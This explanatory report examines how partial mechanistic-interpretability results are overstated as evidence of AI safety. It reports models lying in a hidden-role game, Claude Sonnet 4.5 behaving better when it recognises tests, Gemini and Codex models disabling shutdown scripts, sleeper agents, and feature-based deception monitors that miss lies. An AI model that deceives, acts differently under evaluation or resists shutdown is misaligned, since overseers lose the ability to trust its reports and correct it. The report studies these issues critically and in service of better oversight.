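# When partial understanding of an AI model is presented as evidence that it is safe

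## What does it mean to say that an AI model is understood?

Large language models are the neural networks behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude. The companies that build them claim some understanding of how a model works in many of their research papers, safety reports and public statements. Most of these claims draw on mechanistic interpretability, the study of how a network's internal computations relate to its behaviour. The results are often sound but nearly always partial. Readers of a safety report have to work out how much such a result shows, because the same sentence can describe a pattern in one part of the network or give a reason to trust the whole system in use.

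AI models are hard to understand partly because of how they are made. Developers choose a neural network's layout and a training procedure, which then adjusts billions of numerical settings, called weights, until the outputs are good enough. Programmers write ordinary software line by line, by contrast, and somebody can usually say what a given line is for. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025), a review by 29 researchers from companies, universities and non-profit groups, reports that developers almost never understand the mechanisms that training has produced. One of its examples is a small network that learned clock-style addition, where 9 plus 5 makes 2. Instead of adding and carrying as a person would, the network used a method built on Fourier transforms, which researchers worked out only afterwards.

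When a user types a sentence, the model turns each word or word fragment (a token) into a long list of numbers. Each layer in turn reads that list and adds its own results to it, and the model computes the next token from the final version. The intermediate numbers are the model's activations, or internal activity. Activations change with every token, unlike the model's weights, which stay fixed from one conversation to the next. Anyone who runs the model on their own machines can record all the activations, but each list contains several thousand numbers with nothing to explain what they represent.

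### The tools for looking inside

Early researchers hoped to understand a network one unit, or "neuron", at a time. But many neurons respond to several unrelated things, so researchers turned to patterns spread across many neurons. A feature is such a pattern that researchers have matched to a concept they can name, such as a bridge, the colour blue or flattery. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, defines a feature as a structure in the activations that both predicts a concept and causally affects its expression. But researchers often call something a feature as soon as it has a label, before anyone has tested what it does. Sharkey and colleagues concede that there is no satisfying formal definition yet.

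A probe is the simplest way to look for a concept in a model. Researchers collect examples with and without the concept, record the model's activations on each, and train a small classifier to tell the two sets apart. If the classifier succeeds on fresh examples, information about the concept is present in the activations. This doesn't show that the model uses that information, and a probe can detect only concepts that researchers thought to look for.

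A sparse autoencoder (SAE) starts from no list of concepts. It is a second, smaller network that breaks the model's activations into a very large number of candidate features, with only a few active at any moment. In the version that Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, trained on a model from the AI company Anthropic, the SAE approximates each list of activations x as

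x ≈ b + f₁(x)·d₁ + f₂(x)·d₂ + … + fₙ(x)·dₙ

where b is a constant, each d is a fixed direction (the feature) and each f is a number, zero or above, for how active that feature is. Training penalises two things, the error in the approximation and the total amount of feature activity, and the second penalty keeps most of the f's at zero. Their largest SAE had about 34 million features, of which fewer than 300 were active on an average token. A person or another language model then reads the texts on which a feature is most active and writes a label for it.

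A sparse autoencoder (SAE) only approximates a model's activations, and whatever the approximation leaves out has no label. Sharkey and colleagues report a test in which researchers replaced activations inside GPT-4 with the reconstruction from a 16-million-feature SAE. GPT-4 then predicted text only as well as a model trained with a tenth of the computing power.

Steering tests a pattern by changing it. Barez and colleagues give the example of a medical assistant that drops its correct advice as soon as a patient objects. Researchers write pairs of texts, one in which the assistant holds firm and one in which it gives way, record the model's activations for each, and take the average difference, which is called a direction. Adding a multiple of this direction to the model's activations while it writes should make it give way less. Subtracting a direction or setting an SAE feature to zero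 works the same way.

A circuit is a set of components or features, together with the connections through which they jointly produce some behaviour. To find one, researchers copy activations from one run of the model into another. For example, they might take the activations at one point in the model as it processes "the capital of Italy is", insert them at the same point as it processes "the capital of France is", and see whether the answer changes from Paris to Rome. The places where this changes the answer are candidates for the circuit.

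All of this is white-box analysis, which studies a model through its internal activity. Most safety testing is still black-box, meaning testers give the model inputs and judge its outputs.

### Where the claims appear

Findings about a model may appear in research papers or in its system card, a report that the developer writes and publishes with the model on its capabilities, tests and risks. Simula, a Norwegian research institute, compared several companies' cards. Its *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* describes them as technical reports on how developers build, evaluate and deploy their systems. A card may include an alignment assessment, which judges whether the model's behavior and aims match what its developer intends. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 includes one, along with tests of safeguards, honesty and user wellbeing.

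An alignment audit is narrower. Investigators try to discover whether a model has hidden goals or unwanted tendencies, such as a habit of gaming its tests or a backdoor (a behaviour that someone planted to appear only on a secret cue). They may use white-box tools, plain conversation or both. An assessment may cite the audit's findings as evidence, but it also gives a verdict on the model, and the meaning of "understand" starts to matter when it does.

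### Five senses of "understand"

This report introduces the scale below to sort claims. Researchers do not use it, and the boundaries between its entries are less sharp than the numbering suggests.

1. A concept is located: some pattern in the activations goes with it.
2. The pattern can be used to change outputs.
3. A behaviour is explained: researchers can say how the model came to produce it.
4. The model's general tendencies are known.
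5. Harm in deployment can be judged unlikely.

In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) divide the scientific part of this range more finely. They distinguish information that is present in a network from information the network uses, whether a component matters from what it does, and what individual components do from how they work together as a mechanism. Their scheme ends at the mechanism, but safety reports must also cover tendencies and harm, for which an account of one mechanism is at most part of the evidence.

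A slide is a step from one sense of "understood" to a stronger one without the premise needed to justify it. In an invented example, a company is about to release a model that will work as a sales assistant, among other things. Its researchers train an SAE, and an automated labeller labels one feature "deception".

At this point they have located something. The feature is active on passages about forged letters, card sharps and cheating husbands. "The model has an internal representation of deception" is a fair, if generous, way to put it. "We can see when the model is deceiving" is a different claim, because a pattern that responds to stories about liars need not be active when the model itself misleads somebody. (To "lie", here, is to state something that contradicts the information the model has in front of it. Nothing turns on whether a model can intend anything.)

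In a test, the researchers instruct the model to sell a used car and tell it that the engine block is cracked. When a customer asks about the engine, the model answers that it is in fine shape. When the researchers turn down the "deception" feature, the model mentions the crack. So changing the feature can change the model's outputs, and the researchers are tempted to write that they can turn deception down.

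That sentence holds only if the label is right. Suppose the feature actually tracks sales patter, and appeared on the card sharps and cheating husbands because they talk smoothly. Turning it down would make the reply about the car plainer, and a plainer reply might well mention the crack, which would be the same experimental result. Labels do go wrong in this way. Sharkey and colleagues cite work on BERT, an early language model from Google, in which people gave the same direction dramatically different meanings depending on which collection of texts the examples came from. Templeton and colleagues test whether the labelled concept is reliably present when the feature is active, and whether changing the feature produces relevant behaviour. Those are good tests, but the mislabelled sales-patter feature could still pass both on a narrow enough set of texts.

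*The Secret Agenda* (DeLeeuw, Sharma and colleagues, 2025) describes a real experiment similar to the invented one. Models played a party game in which they held a hidden role and did better by denying it. All 38 models tested lied at least once. In the part of the study that used public SAEs for Google's Gemma models, features with automatic labels such as "deception and betrayal" stayed inactive during most of the lies. In Meta's Llama 3.3 70B, the team turned more than a hundred deception-related features up and down, and the model kept lying. Turning down a banana feature in the same way did keep bananas out of the answers. The samples were small, as few as two games for some models, and the researchers call the findings preliminary. They cannot say whether the labels failed to help them detect or control lying because the labels were wrong or because lying depends on something more spread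 out than any single feature.

Suppose the invented company's "deception" label is correct, and its researchers go on to trace the circuit behind the one false answer about the car. They find that the mention of the crack in the instructions and the order to sell together activate the "deception" feature, which makes "fine shape" more likely and "cracked" less likely. Swapping in activations from a run about an undamaged car confirms the main links. Tracing the circuit is harder than finding the feature or steering with it, but it explains only one answer to one question.

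The claim "We understand why the model lies to customers" covers much more, and it requires the effect to hold on other inputs, such as other goods, other faults, or a customer who writes in Portuguese or asks three times. Barez and colleagues report that steering directions often lose their force on tasks related to, but different from, those that supplied the examples. No error message appears when a direction stops working. Circuits have a similar weakness. Sharkey and colleagues note that a circuit can match the model's average performance on a task but be a poor guide to any single case.

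Interventions can also mislead researchers about what a component does. Hu and colleagues describe experiments in which briefly silencing a certain region of a zebra finch's brain disrupts the bird's song at once, while destroying the region permanently impairs the song only for a while. The sudden silencing had upset the circuits downstream, so that result alone would have led researchers to overestimate the region's role. In neural networks, researchers can also underestimate a component's role, because later components sometimes make up part of the loss when it is disabled. Even careful studies of networks vastly simpler than a commercial model have produced incomplete explanations. Barez and colleagues trace three successive accounts of how networks trained on a single mathematical task, combining the elements of a group, arrive at their answers. Each of the later two studies found the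 earlier accounts incomplete.

The company next goes from detecting lying to claiming honesty. It runs 4,000 test conversations and finds the "deception" feature strongly active in 12 of them. Someone then writes that the model is honest in 99.7% of cases.

That figure is the true rate of lying only if the model has no other route to a lie. If the model lied in 100 of the 4,000 conversations, and 88 of those lies did not involve the feature, the monitor would still report 12. The true rate would be 2.5%, more than eight times the reported one, and the feature's record would not reveal the gap. Researchers commonly find other routes to a behaviour. They have found a single direction that makes models refuse harmful requests or stop refusing them, and Barez and colleagues warn that it need not be the only way a model represents refusal. They also imagine a team that examines 30% of a model's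 computations and announces that it found no deception circuit, when one could be in the other 70%. Real teams can't even know their percentage, because nobody can currently measure what share of a large model's computation an analysis has covered. Barez and colleagues recommend that researchers state what they examined and limit their claim to it. *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025), another survey, concludes that present methods explain valuable pieces of a network but not the whole.

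The monitor still has some use. Sharkey and colleagues point out that researchers may struggle to tell a feature that merely detects deception from a mechanism that causes it, and that a crude alarm that responds to both can still help catch the mechanism. The 12 conversations in which the feature was active deserve a close reading. But the company can't justifiably call the other 3,988 honest on this evidence, because an inactive feature is little evidence of honesty until somebody has shown that lies reliably activate it.

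Finally, the result appears in the release document, in a sentence such as "internal analysis found little sign of deception, and we judge the risk of harm in deployment to be low". This judgment depends on the tests resembling actual use. The 4,000 conversations were short, in English, and written by people who were looking for lies about products, but customers will bring long disputes, and some will try to manipulate the assistant. The model may also behave differently during tests. Researchers say a model has evaluation awareness when it represents, in words or only internally, that it is being tested. A model with that capacity could be most honest when somebody is measuring its honesty.

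Even perfectly realistic tests can miss rare lies. A kind of lie that occurs once in 10,000 conversations has about a two-in-three chance of never appearing in 4,000 tests, but it would appear about a thousand times in ten million conversations with customers. Honesty is also only one part of safety, since an assistant that never lies can still get the facts wrong and give dangerous advice about a cracked engine.

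The company's evidence supports weaker claims than those in any of its summaries. A pattern labeled "deception" contributed to one false answer about a car, turning the pattern down changed that answer, and the pattern was seldom strongly active in 4,000 test conversations of a particular kind. These findings are useful before a release and would justify more tests of the sales assistant, but deciding whether to release it requires other evidence.

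### One verb for all of it

The gaps between these five senses are plain when they are written out, but easy to miss in a published document, because ordinary English uses the same few verbs for all of them. "We understand how the model represents deception", "we understand why the model deceived the customer" and "we understand our model well enough to release it" are different claims, yet each sounds like a natural continuation of the one before. "See" and "know" are ambiguous in the same way. To see a deception feature is to see a row of numbers with a label attached, yet the phrase suggests catching the model in the act of deceiving. Once a team has spoken of "the deception feature" for a few weeks, its wording no longer shows that the label might be wrong.

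Technical definitions do not settle what it means to understand a model. Sharkey and colleagues define understanding a network's decision-making as the ability to use knowledge of its mechanisms to predict its behaviour, "even on arbitrary inputs", or to accomplish other practical goals. Either ability is enough, but the first is far more demanding. Predicting a large model's behaviour on arbitrary inputs is far beyond anything the field has done, whereas a team could meet the definition by using what it knows of a feature to keep bananas out of a model's answers. Teams with either ability could correctly say, by this definition, that they understand something about how the network decides. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) notes that interpretability researchers do not yet share a formal definition of a "mechanistic description" either, so an author who wants to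 be exact has no standard term to use.

Sharkey and colleagues write that researchers have commonly treated hypotheses about a component as conclusions, and that a faithful explanation is often hard to tell from a merely plausible one. In their three-stage procedure, researchers break the network into parts, propose what each part does, and then test the proposal against predictions. A label on a feature is a proposal from the second stage. After a finding has passed from a research team to a safety report and then to a press office, the reader may not be able to tell whether it was ever tested.

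The ambiguity that leads some people to overrate the evidence can also lead others to underrate it. "Nobody understands how these models work" is fair if it means that nobody can predict what a large model will do across the situations it will meet, but false if it means that researchers have found nothing inside. Barez and colleagues open their survey by saying that people do not understand how neural networks work or reliably control what they do, then spend well over a hundred pages on features, circuits and interventions that researchers have found and tested. The opening uses "understand" in the first sense, so it is consistent with the rest, but a reader who takes away only that sentence will underestimate how much researchers have found.

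## How can one tell that a claim says more than its evidence?

A reader can compare a claim with its evidence by placing both on the causal ladder devised by the computer scientist Judea Pearl. The ladder has three rungs: association (what goes together with what), intervention (what happens when somebody changes something) and the counterfactual (what would have happened in a particular case if something had been different). *Position: Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi et al., 2026) uses it to sort claims about the insides of language models. If the wording of a claim belongs on a higher rung than the experiment behind it, the claim goes beyond its evidence.

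### What each kind of evidence supports

Suppose researchers train a probe on a model's activations to tell several hundred requests that the model refuses from several hundred that it answers. If the probe works, they can say that the activations predict a refusal, but not yet that the model uses the pattern they found to decide whether to refuse. The refused requests probably differ from the others in many ways, and if most of them mention weapons, the probe may be detecting mentions of weapons. Joshi and colleagues make the same distinction for a probe that recognises positive and negative texts with 92% accuracy.

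Next, the researchers turn the pattern into a direction v and add it to the activations h while the model writes. The model now refuses to give a recipe for pancakes. In Pearl's notation they have measured

p(y | do(h := h + αv))

which is the probability of an output y when somebody sets the activations to h plus α times v. The "do" separates this from the probability of y on occasions when the activations happen to look that way. It is evidence from intervention, and it supports a claim about control: adding v makes refusal more likely on prompts like the ones tested. Joshi and colleagues discuss steering vectors of this kind and warn against concluding that the model has a "refusal variable" through which its own decisions pass. The vector may mix several concepts, other vectors may work just as well, and the push may take a route that the model's ordinary refusals never take. Better evidence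 would be that v still works on quite different texts and changes little besides refusal.

A nursing student asks a model what dose of paracetamol is lethal, and the model declines to answer. Would it have answered if it had not represented the question as dangerous? Pearl's method for answering such questions about a single case has three steps: infer the background conditions from what actually happened, change the one factor in question, and compute the new outcome with the background conditions held fixed. Joshi and colleagues argue that copying activations from one run into another performs only the second step.

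Researchers can rerun a network on exactly the same prompt and see what it writes when they replace some of its numbers, which no doctor can do with a patient. But a rerun rarely answers the question about the student. That question concerns the concept "dangerous", and researchers rarely know both which numbers carry that concept and what else would have been different without it. Even a good answer would cover only that one refusal, so a counterfactual claim is harder to establish than a claim about average effects without being broader.

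### Readable, sufficient, unique

The step from "readable" to "used" is the easiest to test, and researchers should test it because a model may not use information that can be read from its activations. Probes recover parts of speech from the activations of BERT, an early language model, with high accuracy. Yet when researchers removed the information those probes relied on, BERT predicted words almost as well as before. Other researchers found that similarly powerful probes could also learn random labels, so a probe may succeed partly by memorising. *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (Lan, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026) recommends first running any such method on scrambled labels or a randomised model. If the method does as well there, its original result is not evidence of what the model has learned.

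Experiments that swap or disable components can show that a component is sufficient to shift the output, and a write-up may then call it necessary. If two parts of a network can each produce a refusal on their own, neither is necessary. Researchers who disable one part at a time will see no change and may decide that neither matters. Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, identifies overlooking causes in this way as a systematic weakness of the tests that interpretability researchers rely on. He adds that dependence does not always carry through a chain: A can affect B, and B can affect C, without A affecting C. A circuit diagram assembled from tests of neighbouring pairs can therefore contain a path whose first component has no effect on its last.

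Lan and colleagues describe a check called minimality. For a model M and a proposed circuit C, let F(M, C) measure how far the circuit's behaviour departs from the model's. The circuit passes if removing any component k makes the match worse:

F(M, C without k) > F(M, C) for every k in C

This check rules out components that are active but don't contribute to the behavior. It doesn't rule out a different circuit that would also pass, so a study can show that it has found *a* circuit for refusal without having grounds to call it *the* circuit. Lan and colleagues point out that the first two accounts of networks trained to combine elements of a mathematical group contradicted each other, although both had passed peer review. They also warn that small choices, such as which altered prompt to copy activations from or whether to measure the effect in probabilities or in the raw scores used to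 compute them, can change how components rank in importance.

A label can also be right on one task and wrong as a general description. An attention head is a component that moves information between positions in a text. Researchers had labelled one in Pythia-160M, a small open model, a "previous-token head", meaning that it attends to the token just before the current one. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) reports that an AI agent repeated the analysis and did not consistently find this pattern. The agent could have been mistaken, so the researchers tested the head on 150 samples of general text. The previous token received the most attention in only 42% of them.

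### How often the wording runs ahead

In a pilot study of 186 claims from 50 papers, Joshi and colleagues compared the rung each claim's wording suggests with the rung its method can reach. They counted "is decodable from" as association and "mediates" as intervention, and put "encodes", "represents" and "the circuit" on the top rung. Of the 185 claims with a valid score, 86 matched their method. Another 76 were worded one rung too high, typically because a paper had swapped activations and then claimed to have found "the circuit", and 23 were worded two rungs too high. The overall mismatch rate was 53.5%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 44% to 63%. The rate was almost the same in abstracts as in the rest of the papers, so lack of space doesn't explain the mismatches.

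Language models did most of the marking. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 extracted the claims and assigned the rungs under human supervision. In a check of 43 claims against the original papers, 84% were left uncorrected. Seven models, including Opus 4.5, then marked all the claims independently. Their agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance, was 0.66 for the method and 0.56 for the wording. The team had set a threshold of 0.6 in advance, so the models did not agree well enough on what the wording meant, though they did on the method.

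The seven annotators flagged between 34% (DeepSeek V3) and 66% (Mistral Large) of the claims. Opus 4.5 itself flagged 42% with a single fixed prompt. The paper gives a robust range of 47% to 54%, depending on how leniently conventional phrases are treated, which looks too narrow given how much the annotators differed. "Roughly half" is a fair description of the pilot's result as long as no one relies on it heavily.

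A more basic objection is that specialists often write "encodes" when they mean "is decodable from", and "the circuit" when they mean "a circuit we found". If everyone in the field reads these words in the weaker sense, nobody has overclaimed. Joshi and colleagues largely accept this. They say that their figure measures how a reader, such as a policymaker who has only skimmed the abstract, could interpret a sentence, and that nobody should cite it as evidence that the findings are untrustworthy. For example, several groups have replicated the findings of one paper in their sample that claims to have "fully" reverse-engineered an algorithm.

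The convention is unsettled even within the paper. Its marking scheme puts "encodes" on the top rung, but its checklist for other researchers gives "X encodes Y" as an example of association. Careful researchers have placed the same word two rungs apart, so readers can't infer from it what an experiment showed. The defence from convention also works only among readers who share the convention, and most readers of a safety report don't.

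A second audit, from May 2026, checked whether ten papers across four families of methods disclose their identification assumptions, the premises under which a measurement settles a causal question. One well-known study, for example, worked out how GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI model, completes sentences like "Mary gave a book to…". Its conclusion depends partly on the assumption that swapping activations does not switch on a parallel pathway that is normally inactive. None of the ten audited papers had a section on such assumptions, and five treated a validation metric as causal support, for instance by offering a large effect as proof of the mechanism. A large effect is not proof, because it could also have come through a pathway that the swap switched on.

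Two people then coded 30 papers, working only from abstracts and basic details. They judged that 19 to 26 of the papers made the same substitution, depending on how strictly their disagreements are resolved. Under the strict rule, it appeared in all six papers on sparse autoencoders but in only two of seven on activation swapping, where researchers have argued about misleading results for longer. The coders agreed moderately on this question (a kappa of 0.43, where 1 is perfect) and poorly on whether a paper disclosed its assumptions (0.26). According to the audit, none of the 30 has a dedicated section on assumptions, but the coders could hardly tell this from abstracts, so it adds little to the finding from the first ten.

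Both groups chose papers to cover a range of methods, so neither result estimates a rate for the whole field, and neither group looked at system cards or company announcements. The second audit's remedy would suit those documents too. Under it, authors would state in the abstract whether they are making a causal claim and name the strategy that supports it. In a numbered section, they would list their assumptions, either test them or say what finding would count against them, and explain how the conclusion changes if one fails. These sections could become boilerplate, as the proposal acknowledges, and reviewers would have to tell real assumptions from perfunctory ones.

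### If the method works, who needs the explanation?

Neel Nanda's interpretability team at Google DeepMind has stopped trying to reverse-engineer whole networks. In late 2025, in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, the team proposed instead choosing a problem that matters for safety, finding a proxy task (a test on today's models that stands in for the problem), and using whatever method does best on that task. In one such task, researchers train a hidden goal into a model, and colleagues who don't know the goal try to discover it. The team had spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders, and says it learned far more from trying them on tasks than from making their reconstructions more accurate.

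Its main example is Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic released in 2025. The model's rate of misaligned behaviour on Anthropic's existing alignment tests had fallen to 0%, but the model had also become much better at recognising tests. Anthropic's researchers built a direction for evaluation awareness from a single pair of contrasting prompts. When they subtracted it from the model's activations, the rate rose to about 8%. They did not know in detail how the model recognises a test, and Google DeepMind concludes that their partial understanding was enough.

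The rise from 0% to 8% after the subtraction was a good reason not to treat the 0% as proof that the model was safe, and seeing this didn't require finding a circuit. A crude tool can cast doubt on a reassuring claim much more easily than it can establish one. But the 8% is not the model's true rate of misbehaviour, because the subtraction only partly removed the awareness. Google DeepMind also says the direction may have carried some concepts related to misbehaviour, so subtracting it could have caused the bad behaviour instead of uncovering it. The team doubts that this happened here, but says it is important to check.

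Joshi and colleagues reply to the pragmatists that success on a proxy task is informative only if it rules out explanations that would pass the proxy task but fail on the real problem. They point to probes built on sparse autoencoders, which did well on data like their training data but failed when the data changed. Google DeepMind makes the same point with the example of a lie detector that catches only open admissions, such as "I should lie now" in a model's written reasoning. It could get top marks on a benchmark and still miss every strategic lie.

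Both sides want evidence that holds beyond the test, but they disagree about whether to get it through formal conditions on what a method can recover or through repeated attempts to break the result. In *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap*, the blogger yogesh wants researchers to commit either to understanding the machine or to improving the metric, but the hidden-goal task shows that a metric can itself test understanding. The pragmatic approach seems right about how to choose research, but when a developer cites success on a proxy task in a safety report, readers still need to know how the task differs from how customers will use the model.

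### What a sound causal claim leaves out

A claim can match its evidence exactly on Pearl's ladder and still be weak evidence of safety, partly because it may cover only some of the model's behaviour. For example, a complete and correct account of how a model refuses requests doesn't explain how it flatters people. Google DeepMind describes networks as having some legible structure, which shows the main factors behind their behaviour, and a long tail of messy heuristics that also matter. It says interpretability has succeeded with the legible part but made little progress on the rest.

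The summary of Rob Wiblin's 2025 interview with Nanda suggests that picking up 90% of a model's concepts 90% of the time should help people "muddle through", provided that other techniques fill the gaps. Taken literally, that is 81% overall, and how useful it is depends on what the tool misses. If the misses are random, the tool will probably detect a plan that a model pursues over a long conversation, but if it misses the same concepts every time, watching for longer won't help.

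A claim can also go beyond its evidence by applying an explanation to models or settings in which it hasn't been tested. Google DeepMind's team investigated why Gemini 2.5 Pro, while working through maths problems, sometimes disabled a script that would have shut it down. The model's written reasoning suggested that it was confused about whether to finish the problems or allow the shutdown. When the researchers changed the prompt to say that shutdown took absolute priority, Gemini complied every time. This explanation is well supported, and the team reached it without looking inside the network. But when the research group Palisade tried the same clarification on some of OpenAI's Codex models, the models still occasionally resisted shutdown. The explanation was sound for Gemini in that setting but incomplete for other models in the same setting. Moving from a test to real use also changes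 the setting, usually by more than the wording of the prompt.

"We found no deceptive circuit" is hard to interpret without some idea of how often the same search succeeds when there is something to find. A feature labelled with some concept, for example, can stay inactive on examples of it because other features have absorbed those cases, so Lan and colleagues recommend measuring how many known examples the feature activates on. Similarly, disabling a component may change nothing because the relevant information is spread over many components. Researchers can estimate how often a search succeeds by planting a behaviour and looking for it, though the estimate holds only for behaviours that resemble the planted one.

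### Taking a claim apart

Pearl's ladder helps a reader check the causal part of a published claim, but coverage, transfer and failed searches need separate checks. Five steps cover all of them.

1. Quote the sentence, and decide which of the five senses of "understand" it needs.
2. Find the evidence that the document cites for it: which model, which inputs, and what the researchers observed or changed.
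3. Write down the missing premise, the thing that would have to be true for the evidence to support the sentence.
4. Look for the document's own caveat. Authors have often stated the limit themselves, a few lines away or in a footnote.
5. Restate the claim at the strength of the evidence.

Google DeepMind's post on Sonnet 4.5, for example, says that Anthropic's ability to evaluate the model had broken and that "interpretability researchers were able to fix it". At its strongest, this claim means that the tests once again measured the model's general tendencies, the fourth sense on the scale. The evidence is the rise from 0% to roughly 8% after researchers subtracted one direction. That evidence belongs to the second sense, a pattern that changes outputs.

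The claim follows from the evidence only if the subtraction removed all of the model's awareness of being tested and affected nothing else, and if the tests resembled real use. The post says that the subtraction only partially mitigated the problem, and its footnotes mention that it may have affected other things and call today's alignment tests contrived. A reader who sees the claim on its own won't know about these caveats. A version that matched the evidence would read: "Subtracting one direction from Sonnet 4.5's activations raised its measured rate of misaligned behaviour from 0% to roughly 8%, so the 0% was probably due in part to the model recognising the tests."

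## What did the discovery of features in 2024 show about safety?

In May 2024 Anthropic announced that it had found millions of features inside Claude 3 Sonnet, a mid-sized model then in commercial use. In June OpenAI announced that it had found 16 million in GPT-4. These results showed that sparse autoencoders (SAEs) could find features in commercial models. Nobody had known whether they could, because earlier work had mostly dealt with much smaller models, and Anthropic's own previous study had used a single-layer network. Both companies hoped the results would help make models safer, but this depended on assumptions that other researchers soon began to test.

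### How Anthropic found and checked its features

Templeton and colleagues trained three SAEs, with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features, on activations from the middle layer of the model. In the largest SAE, 65% of the features were dead, meaning they never became active in a sample of 10 million tokens, which left about 12 million working features. The SAEs' reconstructions accounted for at least 65% of the variance in the activations, so the features left up to 35% unexplained. The SAEs' training text contained no conversations in the format customers use with Claude, but the features responded to such conversations anyway.

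To check the labels, the researchers gave another model, Claude 3 Opus, about 1,000 activations of each of four features and asked it to score how well the text matched the label, from 0 to 3. When the Golden Gate Bridge feature was strongly active, the text almost always mentioned the bridge. The feature was also weakly active on text about other bridges and San Francisco landmarks. The researchers had picked these four features because their meanings looked simple, so they also compared 100 random features with 100 random neurons. An automated labeller described the features much more successfully than the neurons.

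The researchers had more trouble measuring whether a feature becomes active every time its concept appears. As a basic check, they gave the model the first sentence of Wikipedia's article on the bridge in several languages, and the bridge feature was the most active each time. Nobody ran a comparable check for deception, where it would matter much more, because an alarm based on a feature that responds to only some kinds of lie will miss the others.

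In the steering tests, the researchers held a feature at some multiple of the highest value they had seen it reach, then let the model write. With the bridge feature at ten times its maximum, Claude described itself as the Golden Gate Bridge. With a feature for unsafe code at five times its maximum, it wrote a short C program that never released its memory and copied text into a space one byte too small, which is a classic security flaw. The unaltered model had written the same program correctly.

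Features connected with bias had similar effects. One active on discussions of gender bias in professions made Claude complete a sentence about a nurse with "she" and add that nursing had historically been a female profession. Turning a feature for hatred and slurs up to twenty times its maximum made Claude produce racist abuse, interrupted by passages in which it condemned itself for doing so. The researchers point out that this doesn't mean Claude would write such things in normal use, since they were forcing it to do something it had been trained to resist.

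The researchers' case study on deception used a single prompt. They asked Claude to forget a word, and it claimed that it had, although a network of this type cannot do so. When they turned up a feature for inner conflict, or one for openness and honesty, Claude gave the word and explained that it could not really forget it. In a separate test, turning up a feature for secrecy led Claude to write out a plan to lie to the user. The experiments therefore made Claude's answers more truthful in some cases and less truthful in others, but they used very few prompts.

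In all these tests the researchers pushed features beyond any level they had seen them reach. The results are good evidence that the features can control outputs, but weaker evidence of what they do when nobody interferes. Another experiment gives better evidence of what features normally do. The researchers asked Claude for the capital of the state where Kobe Bryant played basketball, then switched off active features one at a time to see how much each affected the answer "Sacramento". The five with the largest effects were features for Bryant, California, capitals, Los Angeles and the Lakers. When they asked about his team's biggest rival instead, the California feature had little effect.

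This comes close to explaining an answer, though the researchers call the example somewhat cherry-picked. It also suggests that someone who monitors a model by its most active features could miss features that affect its answers. Only three of the ten most active features on the prompt about the capital were among the ten that most affected the answer. The Lakers feature ranked 70th by activity.

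### One result in three documents

Anthropic published an announcement for general readers alongside the research paper, describing the work as the first detailed look inside a modern commercial language model. Time magazine reported on the work the same week. The table compares what the three documents said.

| | Research paper | Company announcement | Magazine report |
|---|---|---|---|
| What steering shows | "compelling evidence" that the labels match how the model uses its features | features are "likely to be a faithful part" of how the model represents the world | suppressing groups of neurons could "alter the model's behavior" |
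| What it means for safety | does not show that any features are "actually useful for safety" | the techniques "can provide a kind of 'test set for safety'" | "could have big implications" for the safety of present and future systems |
| How much remains unfound | probably "orders of magnitude short" of all the features | "a small subset of all the concepts" | "nowhere near the true number" |

All three documents state that most of the features had not been found, so this caveat reached the magazine's readers intact, but the claims about safety changed more from one document to the next.

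The paper also uses the phrase "test set for safety", but to describe a hope. Researchers normally judge a model on examples held back from training, and the hope is that examining a model's internals could similarly reveal whether a model that seems safe during training will stay safe in use. Templeton and colleagues write that this would require their analysis to hold on inputs unlike those they had studied. They were encouraged that features learned from text alone also responded to images, and that features often responded both to discussions of a concept and to instances of it, but they warned readers not to infer too much from either finding.

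In its announcement, Anthropic presented the hope as something the techniques "can" do and left out the condition about unfamiliar inputs. It added that the techniques could look for problems that remain after training has removed every fault visible in a model's answers. The paper contains no experiment of this kind, though the ability would be very valuable. It leaves for later work the question of which features become active in a "sleeper agent", a model that researchers have deliberately trained to hide bad behaviour until it receives a cue.

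The overstatement about steering began in the paper. Turning the bridge feature up to ten times its maximum shows only that the label predicts what the feature does at that level. The researchers took results of this kind as compelling evidence of how the model uses its features, and the announcement repeated the inference in slightly stronger terms. Near the end of the same announcement, however, Anthropic correctly wrote that understanding a model's representations "doesn't tell us how it uses them", and that researchers still had to find the circuits.

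Time reported that stimulating the neurons for the unsafe-code feature produced code with a security flaw, and that suppressing them produced harmless code. The main text of the paper describes only the first result for that feature. Time may have merged that experiment with another in the paper, which suppressed a neighbouring feature for errors in code. With that feature turned far down, Claude ignored a misspelt variable name and gave the output that correct code would have produced. With a small change to the prompt, it rewrote the code without the mistake.

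Turning a feature up shows one way to make the model write bad code, but turning it down prevents bad code only if the model has no other way to produce it. Time reported that the researchers could change the model's behaviour by suppressing features for bias, fraud, toxic speech and manipulation, but almost all the safety experiments in the paper's main text turned features up.

Chris Olah, who led the research, made the most careful statement in the article. He said that if researchers could really understand these systems, which "would require a lot of progress", they could perhaps tell models that are safe from models that only look safe. Finding millions of features doesn't meet that condition, as he made clear, but someone who reads his remark in a story about a breakthrough could easily think the discovery nearly does.

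Olah was less guarded elsewhere in the article. He said that connecting interpretability with AI safety had once seemed a distant hope, but that he no longer saw it that way. He was right if he meant that researchers now had safety-related features to study in a real product, but his own paper disclaims the stronger reading, that the features had made a model safer.

Not every press report strengthened the claims. Axios' *Anthropic scientists map a language model's brain* (2024) reported that the researchers had mapped "portions" of the model's mind, and that the work might "some day" make such programs easier to understand and control. Anthropic was also more cautious in another document, its *Interpretability info sheet*, which described precise control of behaviour through features as something "we might be able to" do in the future.

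### OpenAI's more modest account

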